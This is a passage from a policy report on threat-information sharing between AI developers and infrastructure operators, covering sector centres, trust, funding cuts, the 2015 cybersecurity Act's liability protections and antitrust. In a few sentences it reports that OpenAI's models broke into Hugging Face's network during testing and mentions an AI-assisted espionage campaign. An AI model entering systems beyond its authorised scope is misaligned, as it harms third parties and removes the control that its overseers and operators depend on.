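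It would be safer to pay for the work that makes a finding usable, such as the engineers' advice on controllers. A government agency or a sector centre could hire the engineers and let every developer consult them. This would lower the cost of producing good warnings without rewarding developers for bad ones.

Legal protection also makes sharing less risky for companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies may be less willing to share threat information if the 2015 Act's protections lapse. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. The protections currently expire on 11 December 2026.

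Gordon and colleagues also worked out a scheme in which a sharing centre charges each member for other members' losses and pays it a fixed sum in return. The sum equals the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Each member then has a financial reason to care about the others' breaches. For a developer, this would mean paying when AI-driven attacks hurt operators. But the centre would have to know every member's losses and how much each dollar of security spending reduces the chance of a breach, and no sharing centre has this information for 10,000 utilities.

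A mandate avoids the need for such calculations. Participation under the 2015 Act is voluntary, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require it. Congress could apply the duty to companies that gather a lot of threat information, such as security firms and cloud providers, or to operators such as hospitals and banks. A duty on frontier developers would be easier to enforce, because there are only a handful and officials could ask each one what its tests had found. Laws already require reports to government for some incidents. But a company can comply with a vague report, so the law would have to specify what a useful one contains.

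The remaining option is to give developers something they want. Operators can offer information about the part of an attack that developers can't see. After the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, a victim's records might have shown Anthropic whether the attack succeeded, which other servers the hackers used, and whether they came back after Anthropic banned their accounts. AVAR's *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* makes the general commercial case for sharing, which is that no single company sees all malicious activity.

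American officials have started to discuss both directions of this exchange. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) relays a Reuters report that President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November. Its members discussed encouraging operators in sectors such as banking and energy to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, as well as standards for how developers share cybersecurity information. The task force hasn't adopted a rule, and the article doesn't say whether operators' reports would reach the developers.

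A sector centre could offer developers far more than any single utility. If each utility's report is worth 0.5 to a developer, reports from 13 utilities are worth 6.5, just enough to make a warning worthwhile. Real reports overlap, so the centre would need more than 13, but a national centre for water utilities might have enough to bargain with. It could give its pooled attack data only to developers that send it usable warnings.

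The centre would have to be careful about carrying out that threat. If an attacker is using a developer's model against water utilities, the developer needs the attack data to find and close the attacker's account. Withholding the data would punish the developer but leave the utilities under attack. The centre could instead pass on reports of current attacks at once and reserve its analysis of older ones for developers that contribute.

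Small utilities would also need a cheap way to take part. A utility's IT contractor could send the centre the time of the attack, the addresses it came from and a copy of any malicious code, and leave the analysis to the centre. That might lower the cost of a report from 30 to an amount a six-person utility can afford.

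## Trust between those who share

An easy way to report attacks won't help if utilities are afraid to use it. Suppose an intruder got into a utility's office network through the account of an employee who left two years ago. Other utilities would benefit from hearing about this, since some of them probably have old accounts too. But outsiders would also learn from the report that the utility forgot to close one.

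The manager has to expect two things before sending the report, and anyone who acts on it has to expect a third:

1. The recipient will keep the information secret.
2. Nobody will use it against the sender.
3. The information is accurate, and isn't a sales pitch.

People call all of this "trust", but a channel can meet one expectation and fail another. A regulator may keep a utility's report confidential and still fine the utility for what it disclosed. A public list of malicious websites is not confidential, but it can be very accurate. A security company may protect its customers' data well but exaggerate the threats its product stops.

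### What the early centres worried about

GAO's 2004 review of the sector centres mainly covered their structure, funding and dealings with government, but also listed trust among the problems they still faced. GAO gathered evidence between November 2003 and May 2004 from the centres' officials, a council that many of the centres had formed, and the federal agencies responsible for each sector. For the centres, trust meant that companies knew their sensitive data was safe from outsiders, including competitors and regulators. GAO found that the centres checked members' identities, sent sensitive material by encrypted email or through a secure website, and passed on a report only with the sender's permission.

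Secrecy limited the food industry's centre. Its members worried so much about privacy that the centre did no analysis of its own and relied on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead. DHS had no written policy for passing the centres' information among its own offices, so a company couldn't easily tell who would read its report.

The centres differed on whether they wanted a regulator as their partner in government. The oil and gas centre wanted DHS instead of its regulator, the Department of Energy, while the highway centre wanted to work with its regulator, the Department of Transportation, and not with DHS.

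Many centres also thought they got too little back. One told GAO that warnings from DHS arrived no earlier than news reports, which sometimes had more detail. According to the centres' council, the benefits of sharing are often hard to see, while the risks are direct and foreseeable. A developer that privately warns utilities on the day of its press release would give them the same reason to lose interest.

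GAO relied on what officials said about their own centres, and it didn't measure whether better protection led to more reports. One of its examples suggests price mattered too. In March 2003 the financial centre's members held a large part of the sector's assets but made up only 0.2% of its firms. The centre added a free basic service that December, and by March 2004 it put its coverage at 30%, though receiving free alerts takes much less trust than reporting a break-in.

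*SMEs' Confidentiality Concerns for Security Information Sharing* (2020) notes that companies hold back information over confidentiality concerns even when the data is anonymous. This is reasonable in a small sector, where a report about an unusual pump in a small town may identify the utility without naming it. In the study, security chiefs at small firms could refuse to share their answers to a security questionnaire, allow automatic processing to get recommendations for their own company, or allow use in research.

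Mermoud and co-authors surveyed members of Switzerland's national sharing centre in 2017. Their study, published in 2019, found that members' attitudes were linked to how much they shared. A survey like this can't easily show whether the attitudes or the sharing came first. People may share because they trust the centre, or they may come to trust it because they shared something and nothing bad happened. If sharing builds trust, a new channel should start by asking for information that would do little damage if it leaked.

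### A sharing centre inside an enforcement body

The electricity sector's centre, E-ISAC, is a good test of the second expectation. It is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces security standards for the power grid and is supervised by a federal regulator, FERC. Suppose a power company finds that an intruder got in through a computer that had missed a required security update. Telling E-ISAC would help other power companies but would also mean admitting a possible violation to an organisation that punishes violations.

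NERC has tried to separate information sharing from enforcement. Its *Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center Code of Conduct* bars E-ISAC staff from telling enforcement staff about possible violations and bars enforcement staff from asking about them. NERC told Utility Dive in 2023 that it keeps the two staffs apart and has a firewall between their networks. Tom Alrich, a security consultant, said that NERC had "built a literal wall" through its Washington office.

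The separation didn't reassure everyone. In June 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, which continues the work of a commission that Congress set up, reported that lawyers for power companies still sometimes advised withholding information from E-ISAC. Ron Fabela of the security firm Xona Systems said that E-ISAC's connection with NERC was a common concern and often got in the way of open sharing. Alrich thought the worries were overblown, and NERC said that the separation had worked "effectively and without fail".

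NERC and the lawyers could both be right. Even if E-ISAC has never passed a violation to the enforcement staff, that record does little to change a lawyer's incentives. A lawyer who approves a report gets the blame if it leads to a penalty, but gets no credit if it prevents an attack on another company.

The separation still allows NERC, which both writes and enforces standards, to use shared information when writing them. According to RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing*, NERC has had to reassure FERC that E-ISAC protects companies' confidentiality when its information is used to develop standards. A company could therefore avoid a penalty for what it reports and still face a stricter rule later.

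It isn't clear whether power companies share more because of the separation. Finding out would require comparing the number of reports before and after it, allowing for changes in the number of attacks. The lawyers' advice shows only that some companies still hold back, and they might hold back more without the separation. The commission nevertheless rated energy among the best sectors at working with government, so a channel can be useful even while some of its members remain suspicious.

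Moving E-ISAC out of NERC would remove the conflict, but the commission thought the centre would probably lose important funding and relationships. Fabela suggested CISA as a natural home, but warned that federal agencies are slower than the private sector at making and carrying out policy. CISA has since lost many of its staff, which makes the suggestion less attractive than it was in 2023.

An AI developer has less to fear from E-ISAC than a power company does, because NERC's standards apply to the grid and not to AI models. A developer would face a similar problem if the warning channel were inside an agency that could also block its next release.

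### The states' centre loses its funding

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments, and its members include cities, counties, hospitals, school districts and police departments. Federal money kept membership free for more than 20 years. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reports that the government announced a $10 million cut in March 2025. The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), which runs the centre, temporarily paid for the lost services, according to CIS's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*. The remaining federal funding ended on 30 September, and the centre now depends on membership fees.

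On the day the federal money ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, about 70% fewer, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Only 21 states and two territories were still members.

The members who explained why they left MS-ISAC cited cost, not leaks or false alarms. Washington State had a budget deficit, and its departure affected nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky decided that membership wasn't worth the money. Connecticut found the money but isn't sure it can keep paying. The three expectations all assume that the channel will still exist next year, and MS-ISAC's members learned that they couldn't count on that.

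CISA described the end of the funding as planned, and said that state and local governments could still get grants, free tools and advice. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that cuts and reorganisation at CISA have left many state and local officials unsure how far they can rely on the agency.

John Gilligan, who runs CIS, called keeping almost half of the states a "huge success" and said the centre's information is as good as before. This is plausible, since much of the information comes from automatic monitoring of roughly 400,000 devices, a number that has fallen only slightly. CIS's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* adds that automation has made up for the loss of staff.

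Good information doesn't protect governments that no longer receive it, though. A warning sent through MS-ISAC in early 2025 could have reached more than three times as many organisations as one sent in June 2026. Small places with little money are probably overrepresented among those a warning would now miss. CIS does give free or discounted membership to 254 of the 1,592 remaining members with annual budgets under $25 million.

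### The council that let companies speak in private

In March 2025 the government also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Under American law, outside groups that advise federal agencies must normally hold open meetings and keep public records. DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023) explains that the department set up CIPAC in March 2006 and exempted it from that law. Each sector had a council of companies and trade associations that could privately discuss the sector's weaknesses with officials.

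When Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended CIPAC, the 16 sector councils lost their legal means of giving the government joint advice. Many operators felt blindsided, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. Two days after the formal notice, CISA told members it would try to "get the same authorities through some other name", according to JD Supra's *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. That took more than 15 months. In the meantime, FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports, the oil and gas sector stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group. Representatives of several industries told Cybersecurity Dive that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive matters with officials.

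Some critical-sector defenders have organised without the government. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, for example, wants to change how the United States plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). Its chairman, Ben Flatgard, leads cybersecurity policy at JPMorgan Chase, according to CyberMaterial.

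At the start of July 2026, DHS announced CIPAC's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

| | CIPAC | ANCHOR-CI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Each industry chose its own | CISA's director approves members and can remove them |
| Types of council | Mainly one for each sector | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional |
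| Open-meeting rules | Exempt | Exempt |
| Liability protection | Yes, according to the health and water centres | No, according to the same centres |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable |

Operators and their associations gave it a mixed reception. BSA, a trade group for software companies, told Smart Cities Dive that it would strengthen trusted cooperation. Errol Weiss of the health sector's centre said that industry leaders had relied on CIPAC's legal protections when discussing serious weaknesses, and that the government still had to address companies' legal exposure. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, hoped cooperation would return to its old level but worried about the missing liability protection and the limited term.

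FDD, a Washington research institute, disagrees and says that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections. The two sides may be talking about different protections. The exemption from open meetings did carry over, which helps with the first expectation, secrecy. Weiss and Walker were talking about the second, whether somebody could use a company's words against it. A former CISA employee points out in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that the exemption never protected CIPAC's records from public-records requests, although many people thought it did. Companies may therefore have been candid under CIPAC partly because they wrongly believed those records were protected.

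The two-year term isn't new either, since DHS renewed CIPAC's charter for two years in November 2022. But operators have since seen a secretary abruptly abolish the council, so they have more reason to worry about a term that needs renewing.

FDD thinks that CISA's control over membership could let it bring people together faster as threats appear, without waiting for each industry to agree, but it wants the agency to publish clear rules and explain its choices. Otherwise, an operator that criticises CISA might worry about losing its seat. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that the founding notice omits many details that were in CIPAC's charter, including ethics requirements, membership lists and record-keeping, and apparently leaves them to future bylaws.

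The former CISA employee suggests a cross-sector council on AI threats, where a developer could describe a capability finding to power companies, hospitals and officials in one closed meeting. But if the companies doubt the legal protection, they may listen and say little about which of their own systems are exposed.

### Accuracy in a community of 4,000

Shared information can be false even when it is kept secret and its senders are protected. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) warned that some members might not share truthfully, out of self-interest. It also noted that earlier research had measured how much people participated rather than the quality of their contributions.

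*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) tracked the output of a very open community, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. The coalition had more than 4,000 members, making it the largest known volunteer group of its kind at the time, and it published a free blocklist of dangerous web domains. The study examined whether so many volunteers would find more threats and whether free data would help defenders act.

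The coalition mostly collected information that the security industry already had. Its quality control kept false alarms low but also moved the list away from the coalition's subject. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the domains related to COVID-19, and much of the rest was ordinary abuse, such as phishing, that other defences already dealt with. The COVID-19 domains were more likely to be new. Existing detection systems had already identified 25.1% of them when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list. A list of 1,000 domains would therefore include 14 to 36 about COVID-19, of which roughly 10 to 27 would be new.

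The coalition met the accuracy part of the third expectation, but it told defenders less than they might expect from a group its size. A check that accepts only what other sources confirm can cause this, because it excludes new threats that nobody else has confirmed yet. Warnings from AI developers raise the same difficulty. Operators want independent confirmation of a new capability, but each week of checking shortens their head start.

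### Developers with something to sell

An AI developer gains more from reporting a dramatic finding than a bank does from reporting a phishing email. A model that can break into well-defended networks looks powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Developers also sell defences against such attacks. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic launched a programme that combines its Claude models, engineers and threat research with the expertise of security companies. Operators may well need such help, but they could then hear about a threat from the same people who sell the product that deals with it.

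Critics suspect that AI developers exaggerate their findings. That suspicion was behind the "90% Flex 10% Value" verdict on Anthropic's espionage report. Their doubts about Mythos Preview gained support when the curl maintainers found that four out of five reports were false alarms. But a developer can also mislead people without saying anything false. It could run 20 tests, publish the three most alarming results and leave out the 17 in which the model failed. Or it could recommend an expensive monitoring product when disconnecting a controller would do.

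A developer that fears regulation or is about to release a model also has a reason to understate a finding. Operators therefore can't correct for developers' bias by assuming that every warning is exaggerated.

Developers can point out that some of what they publish is bad for sales. Anthropic admitted Claude's mistakes in its espionage report and quickly corrected its inflated figure for the speed of the attack. OpenAI gained no obvious commercial advantage from reporting that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Such admissions are some evidence of honesty, though a company can still choose which ones to make.

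Outside tests are better evidence, and so far they have partly supported the developers. Epoch AI's index supported the claims about Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, but not those about finding flaws. In April, AISI also reported an unfavorable result, the model's failure on Cooling Tower.

Outside testing can make developers' announcements more reliable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 40 of 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and their developers all announce it. Half of the other 60 developers exaggerate and announce it too. Of the 70 announcements, 40 are true, or 57%. Suppose an outside tester then confirms nine in ten of the true announcements and one in ten of the false ones. It confirms 36 true announcements and 3 false ones, so 92% of the confirmed announcements are true.

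How much certainty an operator needs depends on what it would have to do in response to the warning. Suppose a response would prevent 10 units of harm to a utility if the warning is true and none if it is false. Disconnecting a controller might itself do 1 unit of harm, so it makes sense if the warning has more than a 10% chance of being true, and the developer's word is enough. Replacing the controller might cost the equivalent of 8 units, so the chance would have to be above 80%, and the utility should wait for the outside test before spending the money.

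The testers aren't fully independent, however. They usually need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release, and a developer that dislikes a researcher's conclusions can withdraw access. A commercial tester may also hope for more work from the same company. A test covers only the version the tester received, which may not be the one customers get. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission once it is released, but attackers can download it then too.

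Developers could make their warnings easier to believe, without waiting for anyone else, by listing the tests the model failed as well as those it passed, saying which defences were switched off, and leaving out any product offer. They could also put the free steps first. A utility manager who reads "disconnect the controller, and here is how to check that it worked" can follow the advice without first deciding whether the developer is trying to sell something.

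## Liability, confidentiality and antitrust law

Before a developer sends such advice, its lawyers will want to know who could sue over it. Suppose the utility disconnects the controller, can no longer monitor a remote pumping station, and floods a street. The utility might sue the developer for giving bad advice. The controller's maker might also sue, because the developer told the maker's customers that the controller was unsafe.

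The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 could end either lawsuit early, but only if the message contains the kinds of information the Act covers. Congress wrote the Act with the traces of ordinary attacks in mind.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act covers two categories of information, the cyber threat indicator and the defensive measure. According to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" at least one of the following:

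- malicious scouting of a network;
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability;
- a security vulnerability;
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in;
- the channel through which an attacker controls hijacked computers;
- the actual or potential harm from an incident;
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

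A defensive measure, such as a firewall rule, is an action, device, procedure or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability on a computer system. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into someone else's system without consent, so the Act doesn't let victims hack their attackers.

The sender must also be trying to protect computer systems or data, and it must keep the information secure. Before sharing an indicator, it must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, recipients must obey any lawful limits the sender places on the information. This probably gives Traffic Light Protocol labels some legal force. A utility that passed an AMBER warning to the wrong people could lose the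 Act's protection for doing so.

A company that breaks these conditions loses the Act's protections but commits no offence under it. Each act of sharing is judged separately, so if a sector centre carelessly forwards a developer's warning, the centre loses its protection and the developer keeps its own.

The protections depend on who receives the information:

| Protection | A company or sector centre | CISA, through its feed, web form or email | Another federal agency, such as the FBI |
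|---|---|---|---|
| Courts dismiss lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Only once a government body receives it | Yes | Yes |
| Sender keeps legal privilege and trade secret protection | No provision | Yes | Yes |
| Regulators can't use it for enforcement | Only once a government body receives it | Yes | Yes |

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private entity for sharing information in accordance with the Act. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that this protection applied even when the shared data revealed the company's own security failings. A utility could therefore report that an intruder used a former employee's account without the report becoming grounds for a lawsuit. Customers whose data the intruder stole could still sue over the break-in.

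A utility that follows a developer's advice may have less legal protection than the developer. The Act authorises companies to use defensive measures on their own systems, but the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, in their guidance, describe its protection from lawsuits as covering only monitoring and information sharing. The Congressional Research Service and the law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), describe it as also covering protective actions. A utility's lawyer would want to settle this question before telling the manager that disconnecting a controller is legally safe.

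Many water systems belong to cities. The Act treats a local government body that supplies electricity, gas or water as a private entity, so a town's water department gets the shield against lawsuits, while a county-run hospital probably doesn't. State public-records laws don't apply to indicators that either receives under the Act, so a journalist couldn't use such a law to get a developer's warning from the town.

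The Act doesn't fully protect developers when they share information with their usual government contacts. A developer that reports an indicator directly to CAISI, the American testing body, probably isn't protected from lawsuits for doing so. It could get that protection by sending the indicator to CISA first and then discussing it with CAISI. The Act doesn't cover sharing with foreign governments, so a developer that gives the same information to Britain's AISI gets none of these protections for doing so.

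### How the four kinds of information fit

A specific software flaw easily fits the definition of an indicator. The Homeland Security and Justice guidance gives the example of a researcher who shares a technique for getting unauthorised access to an industrial control system. The Congressional Research Service says the Act's definitions don't explicitly cover operational technology, but the definition of "information system" names industrial control systems and the small programmable controllers that run pumps.

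Threat data fits best. Indicators include attackers' addresses, malware and methods. In one example from the guidance, which resembles an AI developer's position quite closely, a cloud company discovers that a hacker has been renting its servers. The company may share the hacker's methods, the technical traces and the victims' names if this helps to warn the victims. A developer that catches a hacker using its model could rely on the same reasoning.

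The developer would still have to be selective about what it shares. The guidance warns that handing over the entire contents of a compromised hard drive, or network logs in bulk, may fall outside the Act. Sharing all of a customer's conversations with a model would raise the same problem, so the developer should extract the relevant parts. The definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer agreement. A customer who only asks a model for forbidden hacking advice may have broken the developer's terms of service without creating a "cybersecurity threat".

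Giving a defender use of the model is mostly a service rather than information sharing, so the Act helps mainly with what happens afterwards. It lets an operator monitor its own systems and share the flaws it finds. An engineering firm that wants to run the model on a utility's controllers needs the utility's written consent. If the model strayed into a supplier's network, as OpenAI's models did into Hugging Face's, that would not count as a defensive measure under the Act.

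A capability finding is the hardest of the four to classify, and on a narrow reading the Act doesn't cover it. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm it. When a model breaks into AISI's mock network, the testers own the network and have authorised the attack. A statement that the model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs doesn't identify an attacker, a method or a flaw. According to the guidance, Congress intended indicators to be the technical data that security staff commonly use.

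On a broad reading, the Act covers many such findings. It defines a vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help somebody defeat a security control. If a model can take over a type of controller, the controller presumably has such an attribute, even if the developer cannot identify it. The definition of an indicator also ends with a catch-all for other attributes of a threat, and it can include background needed to understand the threat.

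Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, leans towards the broad reading. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says one can make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. But he wants Congress to update them, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI and that some observers consider wider definitions vital.

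The broad reading seems reasonable for a finding that names a type of equipment and explains how the model got in. It is much weaker for a general statement that models can now beat well-defended networks. Developers who add technical detail bring a warning closer to the legal definition, but they also make a leaked copy more useful to attackers.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by including an instruction, such as "Disconnect the controller from the internet." This is a procedure that prevents a suspected threat, so it fits the definition of a defensive measure without revealing how the attack works. The guidance also lets companies include an explanation that recipients need to use the measure properly. A developer could argue that a sentence about its test results is such an explanation, but a cautious lawyer might not want to be the first to make that argument in court.

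Stretching the definition to every capability finding could restrict how governments use those findings. Governments can't use protected information to regulate a company's lawful activity, except to inform rules about protecting computer systems. A developer might share a finding with CISA and later argue that no agency may rely on it when deciding whether to restrict the model. If Congress adds AI test results to the Act, it should say whether this limit applies to them.

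### The lapse of 2025

The Act's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It remained expired for six weeks, until the law that ended the federal government shutdown revived it on 12 November and extended it to 30 January 2026. Congress changed nothing else in the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A later spending law extended it to 30 September 2026, and another extended it to 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

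Most of the people involved want a longer renewal. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would extend the Act to 2035, and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has two bipartisan bills that would do the same. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked them. He wants an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, and he is angry about earlier work on online content at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Peters has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act, which has the same abbreviation, and two of the renewal bills would rename the Act.

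*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November 2026 to include a ten-year renewal of the law in the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill includes one, but the Senate version doesn't. The groups argued that AI systems now exploit flaws so quickly that defenders have to share information faster, and that how fast they can share depends on the legal certainty the law provides.

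The lapse provided some evidence on that last claim, most of it against. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026, a year after the Act first expired, that there hadn't been "too much change" in sharing. During the lapse, the security company Halcyon told MeriTalk it would carry on as though the protections were still in place. CISA kept its automated feed running, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025). Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing centre, said it would continue sharing with or without the Act, and pointed to its membership agreements and anonymous reporting.

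Some companies were more cautious. iDrop News' *Government Shutdown Puts US Cybersecurity at Risk* cites a Washington Post report that some corporate legal departments advised against continuing earlier practices. In *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised clients that sharing was still legal but had become riskier, and that they should record their reasons for sharing.

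The lapse has several weaknesses as an experiment. None of these accounts gives the number of reports before and during it, so "not much change" is an impression. The shutdown began at almost the same time, and CISA had already lost hundreds of staff, so a fall in sharing could have had other causes. Many companies also expected Congress to revive the Act soon. A Senate bill described in Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC TLP White Hacking Healthcare* (2025) would have restored the protections retroactively to 1 October. Halcyon said it was acting in anticipation of a renewal, and it might have behaved differently if the Act had expired permanently.

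The lapse also mainly affected existing channels. FS-ISAC and other centres had operated for years before 2015 and could fall back on their contracts and habits. Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, recalls that before the Act, sharing groups often spent months, and in extreme cases years, debating antitrust agreements and privacy rules (Friedman (2025), in *Cybersecurity Coalition emphasizes info-sharing process enhanced by CISA 2015*). A new channel between AI developers and utilities would have to settle the same issues. If its members spent five months on the paperwork, an open-weight model might reach the same capability before they sent the first warning.

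Contracts can replace only some of the Act's protections. A confidentiality agreement lets a developer sue a utility that leaks its warning, but it doesn't stop the controller's maker, which never signed it, from suing the developer. It also generally can't override a public-records law. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* recommends starting with the Act's protections and adding contract terms where the Act might not apply. Its example is Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, whose activities the Act may not fully cover.

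### What a developer risks by telling

Suppose a developer warns water utilities in March that its model can take over their controllers, but leaves the model on sale. In June an attacker uses the model to shut down a town's water. The town sues the developer for selling a dangerous product and cites the March warning as evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

The 2015 Act probably wouldn't prevent this. It blocks lawsuits over sharing information, but the town is suing over the attack. The protections listed by the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice don't include a ban on using a warning as evidence. American courts don't let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to a repair the defendant made after the injury, but that rule wouldn't cover a warning sent three months before the injury.

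The warning will help the developer's own defence more if the developer also made the model safer, for example by blocking requests to attack controllers. A developer that warns others but changes nothing may have the hardest record to defend.

**Trade secrets** are easier to protect. A company can lose a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the Act, giving covered information to the federal government doesn't count against the company, but the Act has no such provision for information given to utilities. A developer should therefore get a confidentiality agreement before telling a utility how it built the system that ran the tests. It can usually leave these details out, because the utility doesn't need them.

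A warning can also move share prices. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation FD, adopted in 2000, restricts publicly traded companies from giving important information to investors and market professionals before the public gets it. A large bank might be one of those recipients, because the same company may trade shares, though a town's water department normally isn't. The rule makes an exception for recipients who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so a developer such as Google, whose parent company is listed, could ask the bank's security team to sign a confidentiality agreement before sharing the warning.

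Insider trading is probably the greater danger. The finding may be bad news for another company, such as the listed maker of the controllers, and anyone who learns of it early could sell that company's shares. In November 2017, while Spectre and Meltdown were still secret, Intel's chief executive sold a large block of Intel shares. Intel said the sale was unrelated but still had to answer questions about it. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping a list of who knows about a finding and forbidding them to trade shares in the companies it affects.

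### What a developer risks by staying silent

American law doesn't generally require a company to warn strangers about dangers that other people create. The 2015 Act doesn't add a duty to share an indicator, or to warn or act after receiving one, according to its official guidance.

Because the developer made the model, it may have a duty to warn even where a stranger would not. Manufacturers often have a duty to warn about dangers in their products, and in many states this can include dangers they discover after the sale. It is less clear whether a court would treat an AI model as a product, or extend the duty to a utility that never used the model but was attacked by someone who misused it. The developer's best defence would be that the attacker, not the model, caused the harm. That defence is weaker if the developer's own tests had predicted the attack.

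Investors could also sue a listed developer if it told them that its safeguards were effective while its staff had evidence that they weren't, and the share price fell once the truth came out. The legal risk here comes from the misleading statement, so a company that said nothing about its safeguards would face less risk.

A developer takes on legal risk as soon as it shares a finding, whereas the risk from staying silent arises only if an attack happens, someone traces it to the model, and a court accepts a fairly new legal theory. A lawyer who looks only at the next few months will therefore often recommend saying less. During the lapse, the law firm Goodwin (2025) urged its clients to assess how much legal risk they could tolerate when sharing. A developer's executives should ask their lawyers to assess the risk of silence in the same way.

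### The law for the year 2000 problem

Congress has dealt with the evidence problem before. In the late 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies needed to know whether their suppliers' products would keep working, but the suppliers feared that anything they said would be used against them in court. In October 1998, Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act.

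The 1998 law covered statements about a product's readiness, explicitly including test results. If a company labelled a written statement as a readiness disclosure, an opponent in a civil lawsuit generally couldn't use it against the company to prove that its contents were true. There were exceptions for cases such as fraud. Customers could still sue if the product failed, but they had to prove their case with other evidence.

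| | 1998 law | 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Typical content | A company's test results and plans | Traces of attacks, flaws and defences |
| Blocks lawsuits over the sharing itself | Mostly, unless the company knew the statement was false or was reckless | Yes |
| Keeps the statement out of evidence | Generally, if labelled | No such provision |
| Antitrust exemption | Temporary | Yes, while the Act is in force |

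A capability finding is a test result, so the 1998 law is in some ways a better model for protecting it than the 2015 Act. A similar law today could stop the town's lawyers from reading the March warning to the jury but still let them demand the developer's internal test records. The developer would lose little by sending the warning, because those records would exist whether or not it sent the warning.

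The comparison has limits. Suppliers in 1998 were describing a well-known fault with a fixed date, so Congress could make the protection temporary. There is no date after which AI models will stop gaining dangerous abilities. It is also hard to tell how much the 1998 law contributed to the lack of serious failures in January 2000, since companies were spending heavily on repairs anyway.

### Why antitrust law applies

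The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information isn't illegal in itself, but it can make collusion easier. If two developers tell each other that they will raise their prices next month, each can do so without fear of losing customers to the other, even if they never formally agree to it.

Information about unreleased models can have a similar effect. If a developer learned at a safety meeting that its closest rival was six months behind, it could delay its next model, charge more for the current one, or spend less on research. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an information exchange against its harm to competition, and they are more suspicious when an industry has only a few large companies, as frontier AI does.

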